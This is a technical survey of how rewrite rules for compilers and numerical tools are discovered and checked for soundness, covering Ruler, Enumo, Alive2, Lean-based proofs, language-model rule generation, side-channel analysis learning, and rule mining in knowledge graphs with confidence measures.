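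### Ruler and the experts' rules

The main test of a discovered rule set is whether it can replace a hand-written one. Nandi and colleagues tried this with Herbie, a widely used program that rewrites formulas to reduce rounding errors. Experts in numerical methods had developed Herbie's rules over six years, and 52 of those rules dealt only with fractions. Their tool, Ruler, took 18 seconds to find 50 rules for the same operators. Ruler validated the rules with random tests, and a solver later confirmed all 50.

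The researchers then checked how many rules from each set they could derive from the other. Ruler's rules derived all 52 of the experts' rules, while the experts' rules derived only 42 of Ruler's 50. The eight that the experts' set couldn't derive included these two:

```
|a × b|   =   |a| × |b|
|a × a|   =   a × a
```

Together, the two rules show that |x| × |x| equals x × x, since the first turns |x| × |x| into |x × x| and the second removes the absolute value. A Herbie user had already complained about needlessly complicated output, which occurred because Herbie couldn't make this simplification. Herbie's developers added both rules. On 51 test formulas, Herbie's output was about as accurate and as compact with Ruler's rules as with the experts' rules.

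The comparison measures what the rules can derive, not whether they are sound. In both sets, some division rules are true only if the divisor isn't zero.

### What happens at zero

Division by zero has no result in ordinary arithmetic, so Ruler's interpreter returns a blank for it. Ruler ignores blanks when it compares rows, as long as the two expressions agree on at least one sample. x / x equals 1 for every x except zero, where it is blank, so Ruler matches it with 1.

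To see what a different definition would do, Nandi and colleagues copied Halide's, under which dividing by zero gives zero. The change to Ruler's interpreter took one line of code, and they then ran the search again. The effect on three simple rules is easy to work out:

| Rule | If x / 0 has no result | If x / 0 is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x / x → 1 | correct wherever x / x has a result | fails at x = 0, where the left side is 0 |
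| 0 / x → 0 | correct wherever 0 / x has a result | correct for every x |
| x / 0 → 0 | the left side never has a result | correct for every x |

Under the new definition of division, Ruler stopped producing x / x = 1 and started producing x / 0 = 0. The researchers found five more rules that were incompatible between the two definitions. With the new definition, random testing took 18 seconds and a solver took 59, and both produced the same 47 rules. But neither method can determine which definition is right. If the interpreter uses a different definition from the program that will apply the rules, the rules can pass every test and still be unsound in that program.

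Ignoring blanks causes another problem, which Schifferer and colleagues illustrate with the first two rules in the table. When division by zero has no result, each rule is correct wherever both sides have a value. But at x = 0, the first rule replaces 0 / 0 with 1 and the second replaces it with 0, so a program that treats both as equalities can derive 1 = 0. Each rule needs the side condition that x is not zero, which no test that skips the blanks will reveal.

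Ruler partly guards against this by not merging two expressions that have no sample result in common, so (a − a) / (a − a), which is always blank, never becomes equal to 1. In *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026) still consider Ruler's assumption of nonzero divisors unsound. They removed it before comparing Ruler with their own tool, Enumo.

### Enumo and guarded rules

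Enumo, which first appeared in 2023 and gained new features in September 2026, is a small programming language for building rule finders. About twenty lines of it reproduce Ruler. Its main advantage is letting users choose which expressions to search instead of enumerating all of them. With Halide's large set of operators, Ruler completed only one round and found 90 rules, which could derive 18 of 725 hand-written Halide rules. A 141-line Enumo program that searched selected groups of operators found 840 rules, which could derive about 91 percent of the hand-written rules.

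Enumo can also repair some unsound rules by adding a guard. For example, it turns x / x → 1 into:

```
x / x   →   if x ≠ 0 then 1 else x / x
```

If x is zero, the guarded rule replaces the expression with itself, so it can't introduce an error. Finding this rule by trying every expression up to its size would mean searching more than three million of them. Enumo instead starts from the candidates that failed validation. It takes each candidate's divisor and builds an expression that gives the rule's right side when the divisor is nonzero and its left side otherwise. Enumo then matches and prunes these expressions as usual. The same approach produced a guarded version of 0 / x → 0.

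A guard is useful for programs that can't handle side conditions, such as Herbie. Some of Herbie's hand-written rules are unsound. One replaces a + b with (a² − b²) / (a − b), which divides by zero when a equals b. Herbie keeps such rules because they help remove rounding errors, and has extra checks to catch the bad results. Pal and colleagues found that Herbie was more accurate with its own rules than with Enumo's, partly because of these unsound rules. A guarded version would be safe, but Herbie would need other rules to simplify the condition.

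Enumo also makes it easier to reuse rules that have passed exhaustive tests. Trying every 4-bit word proves a rule only for 4-bit words. For example, shifting a 4-bit word left by four places always gives zero, but shifting an 8-bit word by the same amount usually doesn't. Pal and colleagues took rules that Enumo had found for 4-bit words and checked them again at greater lengths. At 8 bits, 230 of the rules passed, but at 128 bits only 210 did. The check at 128 bits took 39 seconds, while searching for rules at that length from scratch took almost half an hour. The 210 rules could derive about 90 percent of those found by the longer search. Checking each length separately avoids the harder problem of proving a rule for all lengths.

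### Candidates from language models

The 2026 version of Enumo can also use language models to generate rules. Pal and colleagues gave three models the list of Halide's operators, some example rules, and an instruction that every rule must be sound wherever both sides have a value. They queried each model twice and pooled the answers into 977 candidate rules. A solver found that 36 of them were unsound.

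One unsound rule can spread errors through an entire e-graph. If someone picked 20 of the 977 candidates at random and used them without checking, there would be a slightly more than even chance that at least one was unsound. The instruction to propose only sound rules wasn't enough. The proportion of unsound rules is also much higher than Newcomb found in Halide's own rules, although people had already reviewed those.

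After the unsound and redundant candidates were removed, the models' rules could derive 93.5 percent of Halide's 725 hand-written rules, slightly more than the rules from Enumo's guided search could. Halide's code is public, so the models may have been trained on many of those rules. The models' rules could derive only 65 percent of the guided search's rules, and the guided search's rules could derive 74.5 percent of the models' rules, so each method found rules that the other missed.

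The researchers also asked for rules about trigonometric functions and exponentials, where no solver can settle every case. For these, they accepted a candidate only if Enumo could derive it from rules they already trusted. For trigonometry, they first removed 13 division rules from the trusted set, because those rules fail when the divisor is zero and could have justified a false candidate. This method rejects any sound rule that Enumo can't derive within its limits, so some of the discarded candidates were probably correct.

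## Proving that a rule holds in every case

Tests usually leave some inputs untried, but an SMT solver can cover them all by looking for values that meet a rule's side condition and make its two sides differ.

### Multiplication and shifts

Compilers often replace a multiplication with a shift, which is cheaper:

```
x × C   →   x << log₂(C)      if C is a power of two
```

The expression x << k moves the binary digits of x left by k places, fills the gap with zeros and drops any digits pushed off the left end. In 8-bit words, if x = 37 and C = 8, the product is 296, which doesn't fit, so the computer keeps 296 − 256 = 40. Shifting 00100101 left by three places gives 00101000, which is also 40.

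To check the rule for all 8-bit words, a program gives the solver this query:

```
C ≠ 0   and   C & (C − 1) = 0   and   x × C ≠ x << log₂(C)
```

The & operation keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both numbers. The first two conditions together mean that C is a power of two. A power of two has a single 1, and subtracting one turns that 1 into 0 and every digit to its right into 1, so C and C − 1 have no 1 in the same position. For example, 8 & 7 is 1000 & 0111, which is 0, but 6 & 5 is 0110 & 0101, which is 0100. To compute log₂(C), the query counts the zeros at the right-hand end of C in binary.

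The query has no solution under these conditions. If they were removed, the solver could return x = 1 and C = 6. In binary, 6 is 110, which ends in one zero, so the shift moves 1 left by one place and gives 2, but 1 × 6 is 6.

A pair of 8-bit words has only 65,536 possible values, which a computer can try one by one. For longer words, solvers usually use bit-blasting, which turns each binary digit into a true-or-false variable and each operation into a circuit of "and", "or" and "not". This produces one large formula, and a SAT solver searches for values that make it true. The search can rule out many inputs at once. For instance, once the solver has derived that C = 1 leaves x unchanged on both sides, it doesn't have to check individual values of x for C = 1.

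It would be easy to forget the condition C ≠ 0, because zero also satisfies C & (C − 1) = 0. An 8-bit zero ends in eight zeros, so the right side would shift x by eight places. In the standard arithmetic of SMT solvers, the result is 0, the same as x × 0, so omitting the condition does no harm. But in LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, a shift by the full length of the word has no defined value.

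### When the original program may be undefined

LLVM distinguishes two kinds of undefined result. Some operations, such as division by zero, cause immediate undefined behaviour, after which the program may do anything. Others return "poison", a marker for a meaningless value. Poison spreads to whatever the program computes from it, but it causes undefined behaviour only when the program needs a definite value, for example to decide which branch to take.

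A compiler may take advantage of both, so a replacement doesn't have to equal the original on every input. It only has to refine it. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by what the original code does on each input:

| Original code | What the replacement may do |
|---|---|
| causes immediate undefined behaviour | anything |
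| returns poison | return poison or any value, but not cause immediate undefined behaviour |
| returns an ordinary value | return the same value, and nothing else |

Under this definition, replacing x / x with 1 is sound without a side condition. The two differ only at x = 0, where the original divides by zero and the replacement may do anything. The reverse rule, which replaces 1 with x / x, is unsound because it introduces a division by zero into a program that had none. Refinement therefore works in only one direction. Because an e-graph treats the two sides of a rule as equal, it can't safely use a rule proved only as a refinement.

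Refinement can also fail when both sides produce the same digits. A compiler can mark an LLVM multiplication or shift to indicate that the result will fit in the word as a signed number. If it doesn't fit, the instruction returns poison. Suppose the shift rule copies this mark from the multiplication to the shift. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 10000000 stands for −128, and it passes the test for a power of two because it contains a single 1. With x = 1, the multiplication gives 1 × −128 = −128, which fits. The shift moves the 1 seven places left, which counts as 1 × 128, and 128 is larger than the signed 8-bit maximum of 127. The original code returns −128 and the replacement returns poison, so the rule is unsound. It becomes sound if the shift leaves out the mark.

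Alive2 checks refinement for LLVM. It translates the code before and after a change into a formula, then uses the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the second version doesn't refine the first. To include a side condition, the user adds it to the original code as an assumption. Any input that violates the assumption makes the original undefined, so the replacement may do anything on that input without failing the check. *Verifying Peephole Rewriting In SSA Compiler IRs* (Bhat, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers had cited Alive, the name Alive2 shares with its predecessor, as evidence that almost 700 changes to LLVM were correct.

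Alive2's guarantees have limits. It checks a loop by writing out a fixed number of repetitions, so it would miss an error that first appears in a later repetition. Z3 may run out of time. Alive2 also checks code only for specific word lengths, such as 32 bits.

### One word length or every length

Proving a rule for one word length doesn't prove it for others. The rule about shifting 4-bit words by four places, for example, fails at 5 bits, where shifting 00001 gives 10000. Bhat and colleagues give a simpler example: a + b equals a xor b only for 1-bit words, where the computer drops the carry. On 2-bit words, 1 + 1 is 2 but 1 xor 1 is 0.

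Checking many lengths is better than checking one, but no finite list of lengths is enough for all rules. For example, the rule that shifting left by 64 places gives zero holds for every length from 1 to 64 but fails at 65.

This is a practical problem for the developers of SMT solvers, who rely on rewrite rules to simplify formulas and usually write each rule once for words of any length. In *Towards Bit-Width-Independent Proofs in SMT Solvers*, Niemetz, Preiner and colleagues (2019) tried to prove such rules with the length as an unknown, k. They represented a k-bit word as a whole number from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1, so addition becomes (x + y) mod 2ᵏ, and a left shift by y places becomes (x × 2ʸ) mod 2ᵏ.

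The shift rule above is almost trivial to prove in this form. If C is 2ᶜ, the multiplication and the shift both become (x × 2ᶜ) mod 2ᵏ, so the rule holds for every k.

Most rules are harder to prove. Solvers typically can't handle powers with an unknown exponent, so Niemetz and colleagues defined powers of two by stating that 2⁰ is 1 and that each further power is twice the one before. They defined the bitwise operations in a similar way, one digit at a time. They also tried shorter lists of useful facts, such as x & x = x, and had the most success when they gave the solvers both the definitions and the facts. No program can decide every question of this kind, so a solver may search forever even when the rule is sound.

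In one experiment, researchers used a program to enumerate pairs of expressions that are equal for 4-bit words. Some were terms, whose values are numbers, and some were formulas, which are true or false. Three solvers then had up to five minutes each to prove that each pair is equal for words of every length. The researchers added every proved pair to the solvers' list of facts and tried the rest again.

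| | Pairs equal at 4 bits | Proved for every length |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 1,575 | 935 (59%) |
| Formulas | 431 or 435 | 409 (about 95% or 94%) |

Niemetz and colleagues give 431 formula pairs when they describe the experiment but 435 when they report the result. Their total of 8,024 solver problems, four for each pair, matches the lower figure. The extra rounds helped only with the terms, raising the number of proofs from 878 to 935.

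The results leave 640 term pairs undecided. Some may hold for every length but be too difficult for the solvers, and others may be false. Another experiment from the same work suggests that false ones are not rare. A program searched for formulas that, at 4 bits, solve equations such as x & s = t for x whenever a solution exists. It found 143, but 12 of them were wrong for some other length up to 64.

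The solvers did worse on rules people had written for LLVM. They proved 88 of 180, and none of the nine rules about shifts, which mix bitwise operations with ordinary arithmetic.

### Proofs in Lean

Niemetz and colleagues counted a rule as proved if any of the three solvers succeeded, so their results depend on each solver being correct. They named using a proof assistant as their long-term goal. Bhat and colleagues used one called Lean. They took a suite of 435 tests for Alive and translated the 93 that had no side condition and used only operations their system supported. Lean proved 54 automatically, and the researchers proved another six by hand. The proofs hold for every word length, except for a few rules that are true only at particular lengths.

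One of the rules that needed a person was:

```
(x & y) + (x | y)   →   x + y
```

The | operation gives 1 wherever at least one of the two digits is 1. In a single column, if both digits are 1, & and | each give 1. If only one is 1, & gives 0 and | gives 1. If both are 0, & and | each give 0. In every case the column contributes the same total to both sides of the rule, so the two sums are equal however many columns there are. A person can see this quickly, but a solver that works with a circuit for 64-bit addition has a fixed number of columns, so it can't reason about an arbitrary number of them.

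Such a proof is about a description of LLVM written in Lean, and that description could be wrong. Bhat and colleagues therefore ran each instruction on every possible input up to 8 bits and compared the results with LLVM's. For simplicity, they also treated poison and immediate undefined behaviour as the same thing. This is unsafe in general because a replacement must not turn poison into a division by zero, so they checked by hand the rules that contain divisions.

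Trivet, which Liao and colleagues introduced in their September 2026 work on translation validation, extends this description of LLVM and has a language model write the proofs. An ordinary program first states the theorem in Lean and splits it into cases according to where the original code is undefined. It proves the routine cases and leaves gaps for the rest. The language model fills the gaps, using Lean's error messages to revise the proof until it works. Trivet accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel accepts it, the model hasn't altered the theorem, and no gaps or unusual axioms remain. At the same time, the model looks for a counterexample by suggesting specific word lengths and inputs, and Lean computes both sides to confirm that the rule fails.

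Liao and colleagues tried Trivet on 74 correct and 74 incorrect transformations of LLVM code. It proved all the correct ones and refuted all but one of the incorrect ones. Sixty of the cases had no loops and did not fix the word length. The 30 proofs among these took about 12 minutes on average, and the 30 refutations about one minute. The refutations are less impressive than the proofs. To make these 30 incorrect rules, the researchers started from rules that were wrong at a fixed length and replaced the length with a variable, so a counterexample at the old length still refutes the new rule.

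Lean can also prove a rule about a loop without limiting the number of repetitions. In one of Trivet's examples, a loop subtracts b from x until x is smaller than b and counts the subtractions. The rule replaces this loop with a single division. The proof shows that the number of subtractions already made plus the number still to come never changes. At the start this total is the quotient, and at the end no subtractions remain, so the count is the quotient. So far, Trivet handles only simple loops of this form and only whole-number arithmetic.

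### Generalising a rule with a language model

Compiler developers often start from a single example of code that the compiler should have simplified, and then have to work out the general rule. One such example is:

```
((x xor 173) & 94) xor 57   →   (x & 94) xor 53
```

The rule with the constants 173, 94, 57 and 53 is correct, but it applies only when exactly these numbers appear. The general rule replaces them with A, B, C and D, on the condition that D = (A & B) xor C. The original numbers meet this condition because 173 & 94 is 12, and 12 xor 57 is 53.

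*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes LPG, a system for finding such rules. LPG first has a language model replace the numbers with symbols and propose a side condition. Alive2 then checks the result. If Alive2 finds a counterexample, LPG sends it back to the model for another attempt. Later steps replace whole subexpressions with a single value, remove or weaken conditions, and extend the rule to other word lengths. LPG keeps a change only if Alive2 accepts it and the new code still needs fewer basic processor operations than the old.

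LPG uses refinement to confirm that a new side condition is weaker. It attaches each condition as an assumption to the same piece of code. The version with the weaker condition is defined on more inputs, so it refines the other version, but the reverse doesn't hold. Alive2 can check both directions.

LPG produced an acceptable general rule in 90 of 102 cases from LLVM's public list of reported problems. It succeeded in 74 of the 81 cases that involved only whole numbers, while Hydra, an earlier tool that searches for general rules without a language model, succeeded in 35. To check that the model hadn't just memorised the answers, the researchers took 62 of the 102 cases from reports that appeared after its training data ended, and LPG succeeded in 54 of them.

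The twelve failures were spread across different kinds of code:

| | Cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 81 | 7 |
| Floating-point numbers | 16 | 4 |
| Memory | 5 | 1 |

Liao and colleagues attribute LPG's failures mainly to floating-point arithmetic, in which a computer stores fractions with limited precision. Floating-point arithmetic did raise the failure rate, but seven of the twelve failures involved only whole numbers, so it can't be the main explanation.

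One of the floating-point successes shows how hard the conditions are to find. The original example replaces the test 2x − 1 = 0 with x = 0.5. LPG's general version replaces 2x + C = 0 with x = −C/2, provided that halving −C and doubling the result gives −C, and that C × 0 equals 0. Both conditions look redundant in ordinary algebra. But the first fails if C is the smallest positive number the format can store, because half of it rounds to zero. Without this condition, the new test would be true for x = 0, although 2x + C would equal C, which isn't zero. The second condition excludes an infinite C.

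The choice of language model affects how many rules LPG finds. In one comparison on the 62 newer cases, LPG succeeded 53 times with the largest reasoning model and 28 times with the smallest model that answered without explicit reasoning. LPG finds fewer useful rules with a weaker model, but each rule still has to pass the same check.

LPG checks whole-number rules at each word length from 1 to 64 in turn, which is not quite a proof for every length. If a rule holds at only some of these lengths, the model proposes a further condition on the length, and Alive2 checks the rule at all the lengths that satisfy it. LPG also does not generalise a rule over lengths if it contains a fixed number other than 0, 1 or −1. This excludes rules such as "shifting left by 64 places gives zero", which would pass at all 64 lengths but fail at 65.

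### Rules written as program code

A verifier offers less protection when the rule exists only as part of a larger program. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 19 tasks that LLVM's developers had already solved. The agents had to write the rule into the compiler's source code. Alive2 can't check that code, so the researchers ran the modified compiler on up to 1,000 small test programs per task and had Alive2 compare each program before and after optimization. Each comparison covers all inputs to one test program, but the rule may also apply to many programs that the researchers didn't test.

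Even so, the check found incorrect transformations from three of the four models, in 4, 5 and 7 of the 19 tasks. Newer models have since replaced all three. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the human developers produced no incorrect transformations. The comparison favours the humans a little, because each model made three attempts at every task and an error in any attempt counted. Xu and colleagues also left out test programs for which Alive2's results were inconclusive, so a count of zero doesn't prove that a rule is sound.

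The agents' most common fault was writing rules that were too narrow. In one task, the original example shifted the number 4 right by x places and kept only the last binary digit. That digit is 1 only if x is 2, so the compiler can test x = 2 instead. The human version works for every power of two and also for numbers such as 15, whose binary digits are all 1. One agent's version handled only powers of two, and only one of LLVM's two kinds of right shift. It was sound but missed about half of what the developers wanted.

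### Learning rules that detect leaks

Where solvers can't settle every case, as in trigonometry, Enumo accepts only rules it can derive from trusted ones. Wang, Sung and colleagues used the same idea earlier in GPS, a system that learns rules for finding security flaws (*Data-Driven Synthesis of Provably Sound Side Channel Analyses*, 2021). GPS also turns each rejection into a new training example.

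The flaws are power side channels. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the digits it is processing, so an attacker who measures it may learn something about a secret key. To prevent this, programmers combine each secret digit with a random one. If r is random, then key xor r is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the key is. But combining two protected values can accidentally remove the protection. In (r xor key) xor (r xor b), for example, the two copies of r cancel out and leave key xor b.

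GPS learns rules that label each value in a program as uniformly random, independent of the secret, or unknown. A rule is unsound if it gives one of the first two labels to a value that doesn't have that property. The label "unknown" is always safe, but an analysis that used it for every value would be useless.

The learner starts from small programs in which somebody has labelled the values correctly. It builds a decision tree of rules, much as ID3 does. If the tree can't separate two values with different labels, the learner constructs a new property from a set of templates, such as "some random digit goes into both operands".

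Training examples alone can't show which property matters. Wang and colleagues describe two rules that both fit the same examples. Each says that the xor of two uniformly random values is uniformly random under a certain condition:

| Condition | Sound? |
|---|---|
| the two values share no random digit | yes |
| the two values share no secret key | no |

The value (r xor key) xor (r xor b) is a counterexample to the second rule. Each half is uniformly random and only one contains the key, but the result isn't protected.

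The second part of GPS, the prover, therefore tries to derive each rule from a collection of known-correct ones. The researchers took these from the laws of logic and from published work that includes soundness proofs. Everything that the learned rule labels as safe must also be safe according to the collection. The learned properties can refer to themselves and so reach any depth in a program. GPS uses induction on the depth, since checking programs of a fixed size wouldn't be enough. No method can settle such questions for all Datalog rules, but the learner's templates produce only rules of a restricted kind for which a method exists.

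If the prover can't derive a rule, it returns a partial description of the values that the rule handles wrongly. One such description is an xor whose left operand is uniformly random and whose right operand is the result of an "and" or an "or". GPS adds this to the training examples with the label "unknown", and the learner starts again. In Wang and colleagues' worked example, from the Keccak family of cryptographic functions, the first set of rules led to five of these counterexamples. After 11 rounds and 27 counterexamples, the prover could derive every remaining rule.

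These counterexamples are weaker evidence than Z3's. Z3 returns specific numbers for which a rule fails, which anyone can check with a calculator. GPS's partial descriptions show only that the prover couldn't justify the rule from its collection. Like Enumo, GPS may therefore reject sound rules, and it then labels some safe values as unknown.

Learning new rules can still be useful when the trusted ones already justify them, because applying the trusted rules directly can be very slow and may never finish. GPS does the hard reasoning once, when it learns a rule, and can then apply the rule quickly. On 568 cryptographic programs, its rules were as accurate as two hand-written analysers and, on average, 300 times faster than one and 900 times faster than the other. GPS also found some rules that those analysers lacked. For example, the value (key or r) or (not key) is always true, so it reveals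 nothing about the key, even though the key appears in it twice.

### When the solver runs out of time

A timeout leaves a rule undecided, even if a person can easily see that the rule is sound. One example is this rule for unsigned whole numbers:

```
(x / y) × y ≤ x   →   true
```

Division rounds down, so multiplying the result by y can't give more than x. If y is zero, the original code is undefined and any replacement is allowed. This short argument shows that the rule is sound, but when Liao and colleagues gave the 32-bit version to Alive2 for their comparison with Trivet, it hadn't finished after two hours. Bit-blasting turns the division and the multiplication into large circuits that obscure the simple relationship between them. Trivet proved the rule in under six minutes.

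Unsound rules can cause timeouts too. The same comparison included 30 correct and 30 incorrect transformations, all at fixed word lengths and without loops. After two hours on each, Alive2 had failed to settle 10 of the correct ones and one of the incorrect ones. A timeout was therefore some evidence in favour of a rule, since Alive2 usually refuted incorrect rules quickly, but accepting all 11 undecided rules would have let an error into the compiler. The researchers chose half of the cases because they were difficult for solvers, so the ten-to-one ratio may not hold elsewhere.

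The way a problem is stated strongly affects whether a solver finishes. Pertseva, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean*, studied a formula that cryptographic systems use to compute "or" with ordinary arithmetic. For binary digits x and y, it is x + y − x × y, which gives 0 if both are 0 and 1 otherwise. The full formula does this for every digit of a word, in arithmetic modulo a large prime. With five minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, the solver cvc5 could verify the formula for words of up to 3 bits, or up to 9 bits if the researchers added the assumption that no number was too large. Their method, which translates the problem back into binary words inside Lean, reached 32 bits within the same limits.

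More time alone often doesn't help. Alive2's developers got less than 5 percent more results when they raised the time limit from one minute to five, according to Liao and colleagues. A person can sometimes supply the missing proof, as Newcomb did for the 123 Halide rules that Z3 failed to decide. LPG instead keeps halving the word lengths and rerunning Alive2 until it reaches a verdict or the words can't get any shorter. If Alive2 times out on a 32-bit rule and then accepts the 16-bit version, LPG counts the rule as verified, although Alive2 has proved it only for 16 bits.

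## Rules learned from facts about the world

Solvers can prove or refute many rules about 32-bit words because the definitions of the operations determine the result for every input. Facts such as where people live or which languages they speak don't follow from definitions, so a program has to generalise from recorded cases to find rules about them. Those rules also cover cases that nobody has observed, any of which could be an exception.

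Learning a rule from facts about the world is inductive reasoning. *Logical Reasoning over Natural Language as Knowledge Representation* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines this as reasoning whose conclusion applies more widely than its premises, so the premises can't conclusively support it. Suppose a store of facts lists a million people, all citizens of the country they were born in. The next person could still be a citizen of somewhere else, so the facts can't prove the rule that everyone is a citizen of their birth country. If the store covered everyone, checking each person would prove the rule, but there would be nobody left to make predictions about.

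### Searching for rules that fit the examples

Inductive logic programming methods search for rules that explain a set of examples. Cheng (2018) gives the usual definition in *AI Reasoning Systems*. The user supplies background facts, positive examples and negative examples. A solution is a set of if-then rules that, together with the background facts, entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

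Ortona, Meduri and Papotti (2017), in *Robust Discovery of Positive and Negative Rules in Knowledge-Bases*, illustrate this with the Obama family. The program has to learn what makes two people a couple. Michelle and Barack are the positive example, and their two daughters are the negative one. The background facts list where everyone lives and who has which children. Here are three candidate rules:

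```
couple(a, b)   if  lives_in(a, p)   and  lives_in(b, p)
couple(a, b)   if  has_child(a, c)  and  has_child(b, c)
couple(Michelle, Barack)   if  has_child(Michelle, Malia)
                           and has_child(Barack, Malia)
```

The first rule covers Michelle and Barack but also their daughters, who live in the same place. The second and third both fit the examples perfectly, but the third is useless for anyone else. These programs usually choose more general rules, so they would choose the second. The second rule is still unsound, because divorced parents also have children in common and the examples didn't include any divorced parents.

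Requiring a perfect fit also causes trouble when the facts are incomplete. If the store lists a second couple but not their children, the second rule no longer covers every positive example. The program may then have to add a rule that names that couple, and with enough gaps it ends up with a list of couples instead of a general rule. Errors in the facts have a similar effect, and Ortona and colleagues cite estimates that up to 30 percent of the facts some stores take from the web are wrong.

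Their program, RuDiK, therefore accepts rules with exceptions. It gives each rule a weight, and lower is better:

```
weight  =  α × (share of positive examples the rule misses)
         + β × (share of testable negative examples the rule covers)
```

The user sets the numbers α and β, which add up to 1, to decide which kind of mistake matters more. A negative example is testable only if the store has the information the rule uses. For instance, a rule that compares two birth dates can't be tested on people whose birth dates are missing.

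RuDiK also learns negative rules, which find mistakes in the store. One is that b can't be a's child if a was born after b. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues, 2024) reports that 85 percent of the new facts RuDiK derived were correct and 97 percent of the inconsistencies it reported were real.

### Mining a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph usually contains only positive facts. If it doesn't list someone as a citizen of Peru, either that person isn't one or nobody has entered the fact. Database designers often make the closed-world assumption, under which anything missing is false. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing is unknown, so a rule miner has no negative examples to learn from.

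*AMIE*, by Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues, describes a 2013 program that starts with a conclusion, such as citizen_of(x, c), and adds conditions one at a time. The condition born_in(x, t) introduces a new variable, t, and located_in(t, c) then connects t to c. The program outputs a rule only if every variable appears in it at least twice, so that it predicts a specific country rather than "some country".

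To keep the search manageable, AMIE drops any rule that accounts for less than 1 percent of the recorded facts about the relation in its conclusion. Adding a condition can never raise this share, so AMIE can also ignore every longer version of a dropped rule. AMIE searched YAGO2, a graph of about 948,000 facts, in under four minutes and found 138 rules. One rule was that people are citizens of the country they were born in.

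AnyBURL works in the opposite direction. It takes a random walk through the graph, from one fact to the next, and replaces the names along the path with variables. For example, from the facts that Bob speaks Dutch, Bob lives in the Netherlands, and Dutch is spoken in the Netherlands, it can derive the rule that people speak the languages of the country they live in. AnyBURL also requires different variables to stand for different things. Otherwise, the rule about parents would imply that everyone with a child is in a couple with themselves.

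### Two kinds of confidence

Both programs have to decide which rules to trust. Suppose that the citizenship rule makes 100 predictions, one for each of 100 people, and that the store contains the following:

| What the store records about the person | People |
|---|---|
| The predicted citizenship | 60 |
| Only a different citizenship | 20 |
| No citizenship | 20 |

The rule's support is 60, the number of its predictions found in the store. Standard confidence divides the support by the total number of predictions, giving 60/100 = 0.60. Confidence under partial completeness, or PCA confidence, counts a prediction as wrong only if the store records a different value for the same person. It therefore leaves out the 20 people with no recorded citizenship, giving 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75.

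Standard confidence equals the rule's accuracy only if the closed-world assumption holds, so that all 40 unconfirmed predictions are wrong. PCA confidence requires the weaker assumption that if the store records one citizenship for a person, it records all of them. But applying the 0.75 to everyone also requires assuming that the rule works equally well for people whose citizenship isn't recorded.

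If the recorded facts are right and nobody has a second, unrecorded citizenship, the rule's true accuracy on these 100 people is between 60 and 80 percent, depending on how many of its predictions for the 20 blanks are right. Using PCA confidence amounts to assuming that 15 of them are. Emigrants might be more likely to have blanks, because their citizenship is harder to establish. If only 5 of the 20 predictions were right, the true accuracy would be 65 percent and PCA confidence would be too high. PCA confidence could also be too low, since some of the 20 people with a different recorded citizenship may be dual citizens.

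Neither figure measures how often the rule's new predictions are right, because the store already contains the 60 confirmed ones. Of the other 40, 20 contradict the records, so if the records are complete for those people, at most half of the 40 are right. Adding predictions only where the store has no entry is safer, and PCA confidence is a reasonable estimate of their accuracy if the missing entries are typical.

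PCA confidence works best for relations with a single value, such as place of birth. Ławrynowicz and colleagues give the example of a sample graph that lists French as Emmanuel Macron's only language. The rule that people who work for the EU speak English correctly predicts that he speaks English, but PCA confidence counts the prediction as a mistake.

Researchers have also tried to learn where a knowledge base is complete. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) describes an adaptation of AMIE that learns rules for predicting completeness from cases where it is already known. Those rules are also generalisations, so they can have exceptions.

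### How the scores compare with the facts

Galárraga and colleagues tested AMIE's rules on facts that weren't in YAGO2. They compared the new predictions with a later version of the graph and, where that didn't settle the matter, checked a sample of 30 against Wikipedia. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *amie yago2*, a page of results, gives figures for individual rules, including these four:

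| Rule | Standard confidence | PCA confidence | New predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| If x is married to y, then y is married to x | 53% | 92% | 100% |
| If x lives in a place located in y, then x lives in y | 18% | 18% | 90% |
| If x influenced a citizen of y, then x is a citizen of y | 11% | 52% | 3% |
| If x died in y, then x was born in y | 9% | 23% | 0% |

The marriage rule is sound because of what "married" means, but its standard confidence is only 53 percent, since the store often records a marriage in just one direction. The rule's PCA confidence is also below 100 percent, presumably because some people have a different spouse on record after remarrying.

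For the second rule, the two kinds of confidence have the same value, which is far too low. The rule applies only to people with a recorded residence, so PCA confidence has no missing residences to exclude. If the store lists someone as living in Lyon but not in France, both measures count the prediction that they live in France as wrong.

PCA confidence is far too high for the third rule. The rule might predict, for example, that Plato was a German citizen because he influenced German philosophers. Influence may be a fair guide to citizenship among people whose citizenship is recorded in the store, since many of them probably influenced their compatriots, but it is a very poor guide for everyone else.

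Across all the rules, weighted by their number of predictions, PCA confidence differed from the actual success rate by an average of 29 percentage points, and standard confidence by 33. For the 20 most accurate rules, the average differences were 32 and 76 points. PCA confidence is therefore the better guide, but its error is still large. Only about 30 to 40 percent of the new predictions were right overall, and Galárraga and colleagues conclude that "Rules can only yield hypotheses about possible facts".

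Randomly generated negative examples can make a bad rule look sound. ALEPH, an older program, generated them by pairing people and places at random, and it learned the rule that anyone who lives somewhere is a politician there. A random person almost never lives in a random place, so hardly any of these examples contradicted the rule. Of ALEPH's first 3,000 or so predictions, 27 percent were right, compared with 66 percent for AMIE.

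High confidence can also rest on very few cases. A rule that has made three predictions, all correct, has a confidence of 100 percent, but a rule that fails 63 percent of the time would still pass three independent tests one time in twenty. AnyBURL often produces millions of rules, so many will have perfect records by luck.

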